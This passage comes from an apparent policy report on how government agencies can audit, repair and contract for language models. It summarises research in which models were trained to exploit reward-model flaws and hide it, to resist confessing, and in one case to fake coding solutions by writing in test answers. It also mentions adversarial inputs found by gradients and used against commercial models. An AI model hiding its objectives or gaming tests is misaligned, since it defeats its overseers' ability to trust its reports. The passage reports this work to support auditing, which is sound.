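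The agency could reduce the risk by using the retrained model only for the subject that needs it. If one question in twenty is about debts and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong, 10,000 questions include 100 wrong answers about debts and 400 right ones. A retrained model that handles only these questions could break up to 11.8% of the right answers before the gain disappeared. The agency would need software to recognise questions about debts, and would have to count the questions that the software sent to the wrong model.

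### Where fine-tuning is worth the work

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the task stays the same and the facts come from somewhere else. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to answer in the required form within one or two epochs, before it had learned many new facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, it still learned the format and kept 93% accuracy on known facts, but learned only about 1% of the unknown ones. This kind of training could help an agency that needs the same six headings in every case summary and has not been able to get them reliably enough with a prompt.

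Fine-tuning also suits classification. An agency that sorts letters into ten categories can collect thousands of past decisions, and checking a label takes far less time than grading a free-text answer. Fine-tuning might also have helped VA's contract review, because contracts graded by VA's own experts could have taught a model distinctions that the prompt's two overlapping lists left unclear. The graded contracts could not have supplied the missing pages or VA's staffing figures, however, and if the experts had disagreed, the model would have learned from inconsistent examples.

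Fine-tuning could plausibly help with specialist language, though these experiments don't test this directly. A prompt can explain 20 abbreviations from medical notes, but a hospital may use thousands, some with different meanings in different departments. Training on well-chosen notes could teach a model how clinicians use these abbreviations. Some of the meanings would be new facts to the model, so the agency would still have to check that it had not lost other facts.

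For a rule that changes often, editing the source documents is usually much better than retraining the model. Suppose a benefit's rules change four times a year, and it takes six weeks to write examples, retrain the model and test it. If each change takes effect as soon as it is final, and staff can't start work before then, the model will be out of date for 24 weeks of the year. Staff could edit a web page the same day. The page also has a date and an owner, and residents can read it, whereas nobody can look up which earnings limit the model's weights contain.

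Editing documents has its own risks, as America.gov showed when it answered from an outdated page. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a test prompt that contains conflicting values from documents with different dates. The model must find the latest value that still holds and ignore values that later documents have replaced. An agency can make that task easier by removing outdated pages from the collection or clearly marking when they stopped applying.

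The two methods can work together. An agency could fine-tune a model to answer from the supplied passage in a fixed format, and to decline when the passage lacks the answer, while keeping the rules in the documents. If every training example contains this year's earnings limit, the model may memorise it. Staff could instead write several versions of each example with a different limit in the passage, so that the model can give the right answer only by using the passage. They would then not have to retrain it every time the limit changed.

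## Finding and repairing faults inside the model

An auditor with white-box access to a model can look for the weights that produced an error, check whether altering them changes the answer, and sometimes repair them directly. Fine-tuning, by contrast, doesn't require knowing which weights were responsible. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers planted a fault or collected questions that a model got wrong. Researchers know much less about accidental faults in models that governments use.

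### From internal activity to a cause

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The activations change from one question to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. Anyone who runs the model can save the activations.

New York's chatbot told an employer that he could take a cut of his workers' tips, although the page it cited didn't settle the question. With white-box access, an auditor could collect a few hundred questions, half with a passage that contains the answer and half without, and save the activations *h* from one layer. She could then train a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two groups apart:

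probability that the passage lacks the answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)).

Training the probe sets the numbers *w* and *b*. If the probe works on new questions, the model's activations contain information about whether the passage contains the answer. That would suggest better training or prompting could get the model to decline when the answer is missing, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses this information when it answers.

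To find out what information the model uses to answer, the auditor has to change something inside it. She could run the tips question once with the page the chatbot cited and once with the state's rule, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from yes to no, those activations carry information that determines the answer. As a control, she should also copy in activations from an unrelated question, because any large disturbance might change the answer. She could also set one component's output to zero and see which answers change.

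If an auditor asks the chatbot why it said yes, the explanation is more text from the same process and is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the first answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models' justifications tended not to match their actual reasoning. An explanation can still suggest what to test. If the chatbot attributes its answer to a particular page, the auditor can remove that page and repeat the question, which needs only black-box access.

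### Auditors against planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model, so it is hard to know how many an audit has missed. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and asked four teams to find it. They gave the model documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to hide that it did so. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

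*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. An agency that downloads a model with published weights often doesn't get the training data either.

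People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an auditing agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of tools. They built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and inventing citations about AI safety, in four versions each. Half of the targets learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

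| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue, without the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the target's answer already written | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Shifting activations towards "honest" answers | White-box | 22.3% |

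In the three best tools, another model wrote the varied inputs and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

The five white-box tools helped on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because it often made the targets report faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued those false reports.

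White-box tools could make a large difference in particular cases. In one target, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more recognisable features, revealed features about AI governance. The agent then found the target's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With a black-box tool, however, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Another target faked solutions by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder revealed features about programming problems, but despite this good evidence the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

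A better agent or a human specialist might well get more from this evidence, so the percentages measure the tool and agent together. They don't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. An agency auditing its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and it can't act on ten guesses when nine may be wrong.

"Black-box" here also includes access that many customers don't have. The best tools require control over the chat format or the opening words of an answer, and a commercial service may not allow either. An agency that runs the model itself always has that control.

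### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. She could ask hundreds of questions and see no difference. If she also found no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations, she would have a stronger reason to think it doesn't adapt. That is right in principle, but a probe may find nothing because the information takes a form it can't detect.

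White-box access also speeds up the search for failures. Instead of guessing at random, an auditor can use gradients, which normally guide training, to find changes to a prompt that make a bad answer more likely. Some of the resulting inputs are nonsense strings that no tester would think to type. Customers without white-box access can still test with inputs found this way, because researchers have found such inputs on open models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

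Their argument also covers "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. This will often be more useful to an agency than the weights. New York's auditors could have learned from the logs, but not from GPT-4's weights, why some questions to MyCity went unrecorded and which page the search had picked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Its reasons are that auditors can easily query a model repeatedly, the method works on any model, the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice, and black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This only partly answers Casper and colleagues, because it leaves open when an audit needs more. The answers also reflect practice only if the auditor tests the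 version and settings that the public gets.

Developers also object that deeper access could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could submit analyses through an interface that returns only the results, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Contracts could bind auditors to confidentiality, as they do in finance. The interface is the least settled of these options. Certain combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet worked out how to prevent this while allowing enough analysis.

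Cost is probably the stronger objection for an agency. On-site auditors are expensive, and few people can interpret activations. In New York, a carefully graded sample of answers would have been a better first use of audit money than a study of the model's internals.

### Editing a stored fact

Researchers have also tried to correct single facts inside a model. The best-known early method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They garbled the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model could no longer answer correctly about it. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see where the right answer came back, and found that the middle layers mattered most.

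ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one of those layers as a kind of lookup table. The subject produces an input *k*, and the layer returns *Wk*, which helps the model answer "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", the researchers calculate an output *v* that would produce that answer and change *W* so that it returns *v* for *k*. The simplest version of the change is

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*).

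For another input *q*, the output shifts by the same amount multiplied by *k*ᵀ*q* ÷ *k*ᵀ*k*. If *q* is perpendicular to *k*, that factor is zero and the output doesn't change. If the factor is 0.6, the output shifts by 60% as much as it does for *k*. ROME adjusts the formula to protect inputs that the layer often receives, which reduces these side effects but doesn't remove them.

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods didn't consistently update facts that depended on the edited one. Putting the new fact in the prompt scored best. The direct edits that Slocum and colleagues tried had the same weakness. If an agency edited a model to change an appeal deadline from 30 days to 14, the model might answer "14 days" when asked for the deadline but give the wrong date when a resident asked for her last day to appeal.

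Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that as edits to a model accumulated, it gradually lost earlier facts, then suddenly lost much of its general ability. This is another reason to keep rules that may change in the source documents.

### Repairing a small circuit

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to repair a type of mistake, such as losing track of a changing quantity in a word problem. They work with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion weights. Their method looks for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce the error. Here a component is one row of a weight matrix and contributes one number to a layer's output.

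The researchers collected questions that the model got wrong, had another model correct the reasoning with as few changes as possible, and added questions that the model already got right. Then they froze the weights and gave each row of weights a switch that could turn it off. They trained the switches to make the corrected answers more likely without making the already correct answers less likely. In a further round, the model answered freely, and the software rewarded combinations of switches that led to good answers. Finally, the software turned back on every row it could without losing the benefit, and retrained only the rows that remained off.

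| Test, before and after repair | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collected maths errors | 0% to 53.5% | 6% to 75.5% |
| GSM8K, a public maths test | 80% to 91% | 73% to 77% |
| GSM8K after LoRA on the same data | 80% to 88% | 73% to 50% |
| Collected medical errors | 3% to 78.5% | 0% to 81% |
| MedMCQA, a public medical test | 59% to 60% | 59% to 59% |

The maths repair of Qwen is the best result here, because errors on a separate public test fell by more than half. Scores on the public medical test barely changed. The medical results look as good as the maths results on the collected errors, but those scores include the three quarters of the errors used for training, so a model that learned only those examples would score 75%.

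There is good evidence that the location matters. Liu and colleagues ran the same search on random sets of rows, each the same size as the circuits they had found. On average, the random sets corrected at most 13.5% of the errors, while the circuits corrected 90% or more. However, the circuits depended partly on wording. Switching off one circuit in Qwen raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on problems about a changing quantity, but only from 17% to 25% on rephrased versions of those problems.

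The method's repairs held up better than ROME's edits when several were made in a row. After five repairs, no earlier one had lost more than eight percentage points. Five is a small number, though, and the repairs had side effects. After the medical repair, Llama's average on eight unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to 59.8%.

The circuits are small only compared with the whole model. The largest maths circuit in Llama covered 1.4% of the eligible rows, or roughly 14,700 rows and at least 60 million weights. Nobody could check a change of that size by reading it, so the agency would still have to rely on testing.

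### Reading every weight of a clinical network

A much smaller network can fit in a prompt. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of networks that screen radiotherapy requests and are not language models. Each network takes eight numbers, such as dose limits, and is supposed to follow four written rules in deciding whether to send the request to automated planning or refer it to a physicist. Most of the networks had 433 adjustable numbers, including weights, and the largest had 4,801.

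The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks through the training data. They gave Claude the rules and the weights, but no test cases and no way to run code, then checked its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks and repaired all 16, usually by changing about three numbers. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decision on those requests.

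One of the planted flaws shows how so small a change can be enough. A request needs a physicist if the spinal cord limit is below the lowest dose that the patient's anatomy allows. In simplified form, a unit in the network calculates

max(0, *w* × (lowest possible dose − limit) ÷ 10 + *b*),

so it switches on when the gap reaches −10*b*/*w*. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.54, it ignores gaps of up to 2.7 gray, the unit of radiation dose. Setting *b* to 0 makes it respond to any gap. In the flawed networks, the relevant unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray, and Claude corrected the fault by changing between one and three such numbers.

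The failures matter more for an agency that wants to approve a model. Of five healthy networks, Claude cleared two without being pressed for an answer. It cleared a third only tentatively, wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and reached no verdict on the fifth. It then repaired the fourth unnecessarily, which made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It also found only one of three hidden triggers that made a network fail for a narrow range of inputs. In four practice networks, it found the planted flaw but missed an accidental one that sent about a quarter of requests with a missing structure to automated planning.

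Several repairs failed when the researchers ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save memory. Claude had written weights so large that the calculation overflowed, and in most of these cases every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A team that tested the repair on one machine and deployed it on another could easily miss the failure.

Ordinary testing was also faster. Comparing all 21 main networks with the rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Claude found most kinds of flaw in two to three minutes using up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights, while reading the weights often took much longer. Conventional fine-tuning also repaired the networks, but it changed nearly every number in them. Claude's repairs were easier to understand because a physicist could read three changed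 numbers and see what they did.

These networks are far smaller than a commercial language model. An eight-billion-weight model is more than 1.6 million times the size of the largest one, and printing its weights at about ten characters each would take 80 billion characters. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra compared two copies of a language model with 270 million weights and could not tell from the weights which copy had been trained to agree with its user. The rules for these networks were also unusually clear, whereas a requirement such as "answer residents' questions correctly" cannot be written as four inequalities.

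### Correctable errors that nobody detects

Even an effective correction is of little use without a way to tell when to apply it. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested detection and correction separately. He gave small models misleading instructions that led them to a wrong answer, and checked whether their activations changed before they settled on that answer. He also tested whether the models followed a correction.

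The method detected a warning sign in Phi-3-mini 57 tokens before the model committed to the wrong answer, which leaves software a second or two to intervene. It detected none in Mistral-7B-Instruct, although corrections worked every time that model kept to the required format. It detected none in Llama-3.2-3B either, and Ruddell had not finished testing whether that model could be corrected.

The warning also depended on how the software picked words. It appeared reliably when the software always picked the most probable next word, but in only 17 of 50 runs (34%) when it picked partly at random, as public chatbots often do. If the software detected 34% of an assistant's 400 wrong answers and corrected all of those, 264 would still reach the public.

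This is weak evidence about models in general. Only three models could be evaluated for warnings, none had more than seven billion weights, and the published examples come from a few puzzles. The misleading instructions may have caused the signal, so an ordinary hallucination might not produce one. Ruddell has not published the full formula and sells assessments based on the method.

He also concludes, prematurely, that later training can't create the signal. He bases this on the ratio between his readings with misleading and with correct instructions, which stayed close to 1 in Mistral. But in one version, training cut both readings by a factor of about 50 or more, and the ratio doesn't show that change.

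The distinction between finding a fault and repairing it is still useful. New York could have corrected the answer about tips as soon as it knew of the error, but the answer looked like any other, and reporters found it. The Home Office's caseworkers can correct a summary from the transcript, but when the summary leaves something out, they have no reason to check the transcript.

### What an agency with open weights can do now

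An agency can download a model with published weights and run it on its own computers. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit arithmetic, before counting the text it processes, and the agency needs staff who can maintain it. Running the model itself lets the agency do several things that a customer with only black-box access can't.

| Task | Black-box customer | Agency running open weights |
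|---|---|---|
| Keep the version it tested | Until the developer withdraws it | As long as it wants |
| Control the chat format and the start of an answer | If the service allows it | Yes |
| Switch off a component and rerun a question | No | Yes |
| Compare activations before and after fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Retrain selected weights and restore the old ones | No | Yes |
| Prove that no faults remain | No | No |

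Keeping the same version of a model is probably the most valuable of these today. The Home Office could finish grading a model's summaries without the developer replacing the model halfway through, and could rerun an old case years later. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

Comparing a model with an earlier version is also practical. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an auditing agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. An agency could use this method to check a model that a contractor has fine-tuned, if it also has the original.

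Repairing selected weights is still experimental. It makes most sense for a recurring error that persists after changes to the documents and the prompt, and that the agency can test with plenty of new questions. The agency should keep a copy of the old weights, test the repaired model in the numerical format it will run in, and count regressions separately. For an error like the one about tips, the agency should check the retrieved page before examining the model's activations.

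## What an agency can demand from a vendor and a person can have corrected

An agency that rents a model can inspect and change only what its contract allows. A resident who gets a wrong answer from that model has no contract and has to rely on laws about published information or personal data.

### What US agencies must request

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets terms for buying language models across the US federal government. The memorandum (M-26-04, 11 December 2025) carries out an executive order that President Trump signed that July. It applies to nearly every language model that an agency buys, whereas the high-impact duties that VA applied to its scribe depend on how a system is used.

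Agencies have to write two principles into their contracts. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

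Agencies must request the first four items in the table from every vendor. They may request the others if a planned use needs them, for example when the public will use the model.

| Item | Must the agency ask? | How it could help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Check whether the developer advises against this use |
| Model, system or data cards | Yes | Compare known risks and test scores with the agency's own results |
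| User guides | Yes | Check whether staff used the tool as intended |
| A way to send feedback | Yes | Report the output to the vendor |
| System prompts, filters and training that affect accuracy | No | Look for an instruction or filter that caused the error |
| Bias tests, their methods, and accuracy scores | No | Repeat the vendor's tests |
| Settings for the agency's own instructions, and features that cite sources | No | Find the source page, or correct the system without the vendor |
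| Changes that a reseller made to the model's output | No | Find out who can reverse them |

The optional items are much more useful for tracing an error than the required ones, which are mostly general documents. Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. The optional items include the system prompt, particularly its instructions for when reliable information is incomplete. New York's chatbot may have lacked such an instruction. Neither group includes logs of the agency's own use, which an auditor would need to reconstruct a particular answer.

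Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to create a process for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The vendor's feedback channel can be as simple as a general inbox, which may receive as few reports as the Home Office's did.

Vought advises agencies to make these requirements material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But a vendor that rewrites a prompt and promises better results has not refused, even if the error rate stays the same. To end the contract in that case, the agency needs terms that also treat a failed correction as a breach, and a test that can show the failure.

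### Weights, resellers and exemptions

M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. This is reasonable for an office chatbot, since developers guard their weights closely and few agencies could interpret them. But an agency that follows the advice gives up the white-box access an auditor needs to test for a cause inside the model. An agency buying a system for benefit decisions could still negotiate supervised access on the developer's premises. It could also use a model under a free open-source licence. M-26-04 exempts these models from the contract requirements, although Vought tells agencies to check them before use.

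Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of other software. Vought concedes that the information these agencies get, and the "potential for direct product interventions", will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. If a reseller's assistant invents appeal deadlines, the reseller can change its own prompt, documents or filters, but it can change the weights only if the developer allows fine-tuning. If the agency terminates the contract, the reseller loses a customer, but the developer may lose little, and the next reseller may supply the same model.

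National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memorandum still covers military departments, whose routine administrative systems, such as payroll, generally fall outside the legal definition of a national security system.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Terms in signed contracts would not automatically lapse with it, but agencies could leave them out of new contracts. Agencies should add the terms "to the extent practicable" to contracts that already existed in December 2025, and at the latest before using an option to extend. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) calls this a "massive loophole". One of her examples is xAI's 18-month agreement from September 2025 to supply Grok. If nobody amends the agreement, it will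 run until about March 2027, and any replacement would come under the memorandum for only nine months.

### Testing for truth and neutrality

Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for safeguards on government AI, doubts that anyone can enforce truthfulness. She argues that language models reflect patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for establishing facts. That helps explain why models make errors, but an agency can still measure how often they do by testing them on questions with known answers. It can also give a model passages that contradict each other or lack the answer, and count how often its output identifies the problem. M-26-04 sets no pass mark, so a vendor and an agency could agree that a model is wrong 8% of the time but disagree about whether it is "truth-seeking".

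Correct answers are harder to agree on when the official position is in dispute. After the CDC changed its advice on the hepatitis B shot and a judge paused the change, a good answer had to mention both the change and the pause. An agency grading its own chatbot might be tempted to accept only the version its leaders prefer.

Neutrality needs a different kind of test, and Vought suggests using pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. Suppose an agency asks a model for 200 pairs of short speeches, one for and one against the same bill. The model writes both speeches in 182 pairs. In the other 18 it declines one, and 14 of those refusals are on the same political side. If the model had no lean, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The agency would then have decent evidence of a lean in refusals, but it would also need to compare the speeches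 themselves, which could differ in quality or tone. It should also count the pairs in which the model refuses both sides, because a model that declines every political request would show no lean but would be useless for writing political speeches.

Prompt pairs are also a fair test only when both sides deserve the same treatment. A model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism, and then why they don't, should give very different answers. A simple test of balance would penalize that difference, even though truth-seeking requires it. Someone has to decide beforehand which questions are matters of fact, and that decision can be partisan.

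The rule for developers is even harder to test, because it covers judgements that they "intentionally encode", and outputs can show a lean without showing that it was intended. A system prompt might show intent, but the principle allows judgements that are readily accessible to the user. xAI had published the instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, so it could argue that the instruction complied.

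### Arguments over the memorandum

Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services who now runs the company Imagineeer, welcomed the memorandum. He told Federal News Network that it was about "truth, provenance, and accountability at the contract level" and gave procurement staff backing to ask vendors harder questions. By then 43 agencies had signed up for cheap access to commercial AI tools, in some cases for $1 or less. An agency paying a dollar has little bargaining power, so a demand that every agency must make could help it considerably.

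GSA officials had already made a similar case for using the government's buying power. In FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, Josh Gruenbaum, who led the agency's purchasing service, said it was looking for models that put truth and accuracy ahead of ideological agendas.

Arrieta asked how agencies could audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and which failures would justify ending a contract for cause rather than for the government's convenience. The difference matters because the government normally pays some of a vendor's costs when it ends a contract for convenience.

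Hickok objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have no minimum standard for the detail in a model card. According to her, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". She points out that an earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. This is a serious gap, although an agency can partly fill it by grading a sample of answers itself.

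Her criticism that user reports usually go to the vendor, which then decides what to change, is only partly right. M-26-04 also requires agencies to have a reporting process, but for "agency users". A resident who gets a wrong answer from a public chatbot has no guaranteed way to tell the agency. Even if the resident does report it, other residents may never learn of the report.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". In March 2026, Hickok saw no sign that the administration had imposed any on xAI, despite Grok's posts about "white genocide".

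### From principles to contract clauses

A vendor can also change a product after the agency has tested it. VA's Copilot Chat, for example, gained web search after the inspectors had reviewed it. In a footnote that refers to M-25-22, Vought advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a model under contract. This is only advice, so an agency that wants notice has to require it in the contract.

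The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to contracting officers, dated 8 May, that gives them a contract clause to use. The clause requires the contractor to take reasonable corrective measures, at no extra cost, after "repeated or systemic" inaccurate outputs. If the contractor materially breaches the clause, the department can set a deadline for a corrective plan. If the contractor misses that deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure for future bids or pursue termination.

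These terms are stronger than those in M-26-04, but the wording still gives a vendor some leeway. The examples of corrective measures are configuration changes, further training and updated documentation, so a vendor might try to settle a complaint by listing the error as a known limitation. The two sides also have to agree on the timetable, and the department has to show that errors are repeated or systemic, which it can do only if it keeps records. The clause helps by requiring features that let the government log and audit interactions.

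The clause is stricter about neutrality than about accuracy. The contractor must "ensure" that default answers don't favour a party or viewpoint, but promises only that it used reasonable processes to promote factual ones. It must also test for bias using "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The letter doesn't yet cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

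The General Services Administration (GSA) has taken a looser approach. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drew heavy criticism from industry, and in June GSA asked for comments on a new version. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted vendors to have to make only commercially reasonable efforts to meet the neutrality and truth requirements. GSA issued the current clause on 28 September. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It is not a final rule, despite the title of Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow.

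| | Energy Department | GSA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reasonable processes to promote factual output | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy |
| Neutrality | Default answers must not favour a party or viewpoint | No separate duty; the government may test for bias |
| Notice of changes | Before material changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety | Within seven days, for changes that materially worsen bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness |
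| Response to poor output | Free correction, then withheld payment or suspension | Government may suspend use at any time |
| Records | Features for logging and auditing | Summary of the steps the system recorded |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly been removed from GSA's clause. It is therefore debatable whether the clause alone satisfies M-26-04, which requires contract terms on both principles. Under a standard of reasonable efforts, compliance depends on how careful the vendor was, so a vendor whose model is wrong 10% of the time may comply when one with a 2% error rate does not. GSA's right to run its own tests and suspend the model at any time is probably more useful to an agency than the vendor's duty to make reasonable efforts, because the agency can act on a bad result without proving that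 the vendor was careless.

Notice within seven days of a change is of limited use for system prompts. Grok's old instructions were active for 16 hours in July 2025, so a vendor could make and reverse such a change with six days left before the notice was due. The Energy Department's requirement for advance notice is better, but it lists architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation without mentioning system prompts. Some prompt changes might still count as changes to a safety policy.

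The summary of recorded steps could help trace retrieval errors, for example by showing that an assistant searched the wrong page. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. According to Mondaq, logs and metadata also fall outside the clause's definition of data outputs, so an agency that wants full logs should ask for them separately.

GSA also holds contractors responsible even when they don't control the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This gives resellers a reason to demand notice and cooperation from developers, but not the power to change the model's weights.

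### Asking a US agency to correct what it published

These contracts protect the agency as a customer. Someone harmed by text that a federal agency publishes can use the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as part of a spending law. The act required OMB to write guidelines on the quality of information that agencies disseminate. Each agency then had to adopt its own guidelines and let affected people "seek and obtain correction" of information that does not meet them.

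If a US department had published Deloitte's report, Lisa Burton Crawford could have used this procedure to challenge the book it falsely attributed to her. She would have had to identify the passage, explain why it failed the department's standards and propose a correction. In 2019 OMB told agencies to answer such requests within 120 days, and requesters can appeal a refusal within the agency. She wouldn't have needed to prove that a model wrote the passage, because the standards apply to whatever the agency disseminates as its own. This helps when published text has no label showing how staff produced it.

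The Act is a poorer fit for chatbots. OMB's guidelines date from 2002 and exclude correspondence with individuals. An agency could argue that each chatbot answer is a reply to one person. A requester could counter that the agency offers the same service to everyone and that thousands of people may get the same wrong answer. Challenging the web page behind the answer would be safer, since the agency clearly disseminates the page. Correcting the page could also fix later answers, but if the model misread a correct page, the page contains no error to challenge.

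Even when a request succeeds, the agency decides how much correction is appropriate. It can replace the false sentence without changing the system or prompt that produced it, and without searching for the same error elsewhere.

Courts have generally declined to enforce the Act. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce sought data behind government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A federal appeals court held that the Act instructs OMB and agencies but gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness. Without such a right, the groups had suffered no legal injury and could not sue. Other courts have reached similar conclusions, or found that the Act leaves agencies too much discretion for a judge to review.

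The argument against this reading is that Congress wrote "obtain" as well as "seek". If an agency can refuse an obvious correction and no court can intervene, people can only seek one. In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), the appeals court in Washington avoided the broader question and ruled against a company because OMB had reasonably excluded information that comes from adjudications. Courts also have a practical reason for caution, since they would otherwise have to settle scientific disputes such as the one about salt. That reason is weak when the error is a reference to a book that doesn't exist, but even then a requester needs a legal right to sue.

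A person may have a better chance of getting an error corrected when the agency relies on model output in making a rule. Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies must respond adequately to significant public comments, and that a court may strike down a rule if they don't. A commenter could force a response by pointing out an invented study. Ascher also argues that agencies shouldn't use model output when checking it takes as much work as doing the task themselves. A lawyer can check whether a model has described one case correctly, but would find it much harder to confirm that a rule agrees with all relevant precedent.

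The Privacy Act of 1974 lets US citizens and permanent residents ask federal agencies to amend inaccurate records about them, and sue if the agency refuses. If a chatbot drafts a veteran's medical history and leaves out a drug allergy, she would have a better chance under this law than under rules for published information, because VA does not publish her medical record.

### Rectification in Europe

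European law gives people a similar right against companies as well as public bodies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, personal data must be accurate. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, called the controller, must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. A person can demand that the controller correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. Under Britain's version of the law, this could help with omissions, such as a missing explanation in an asylum summary, but the applicant has to know that the summary exists, and the Home Office doesn't tell her.

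Rectification is fairly simple when an agency keeps a model's output in a file, because the agency is normally the controller and its staff can edit the false sentence. It is much less clear what a developer has to correct when a chatbot generates a false sentence anew each time.

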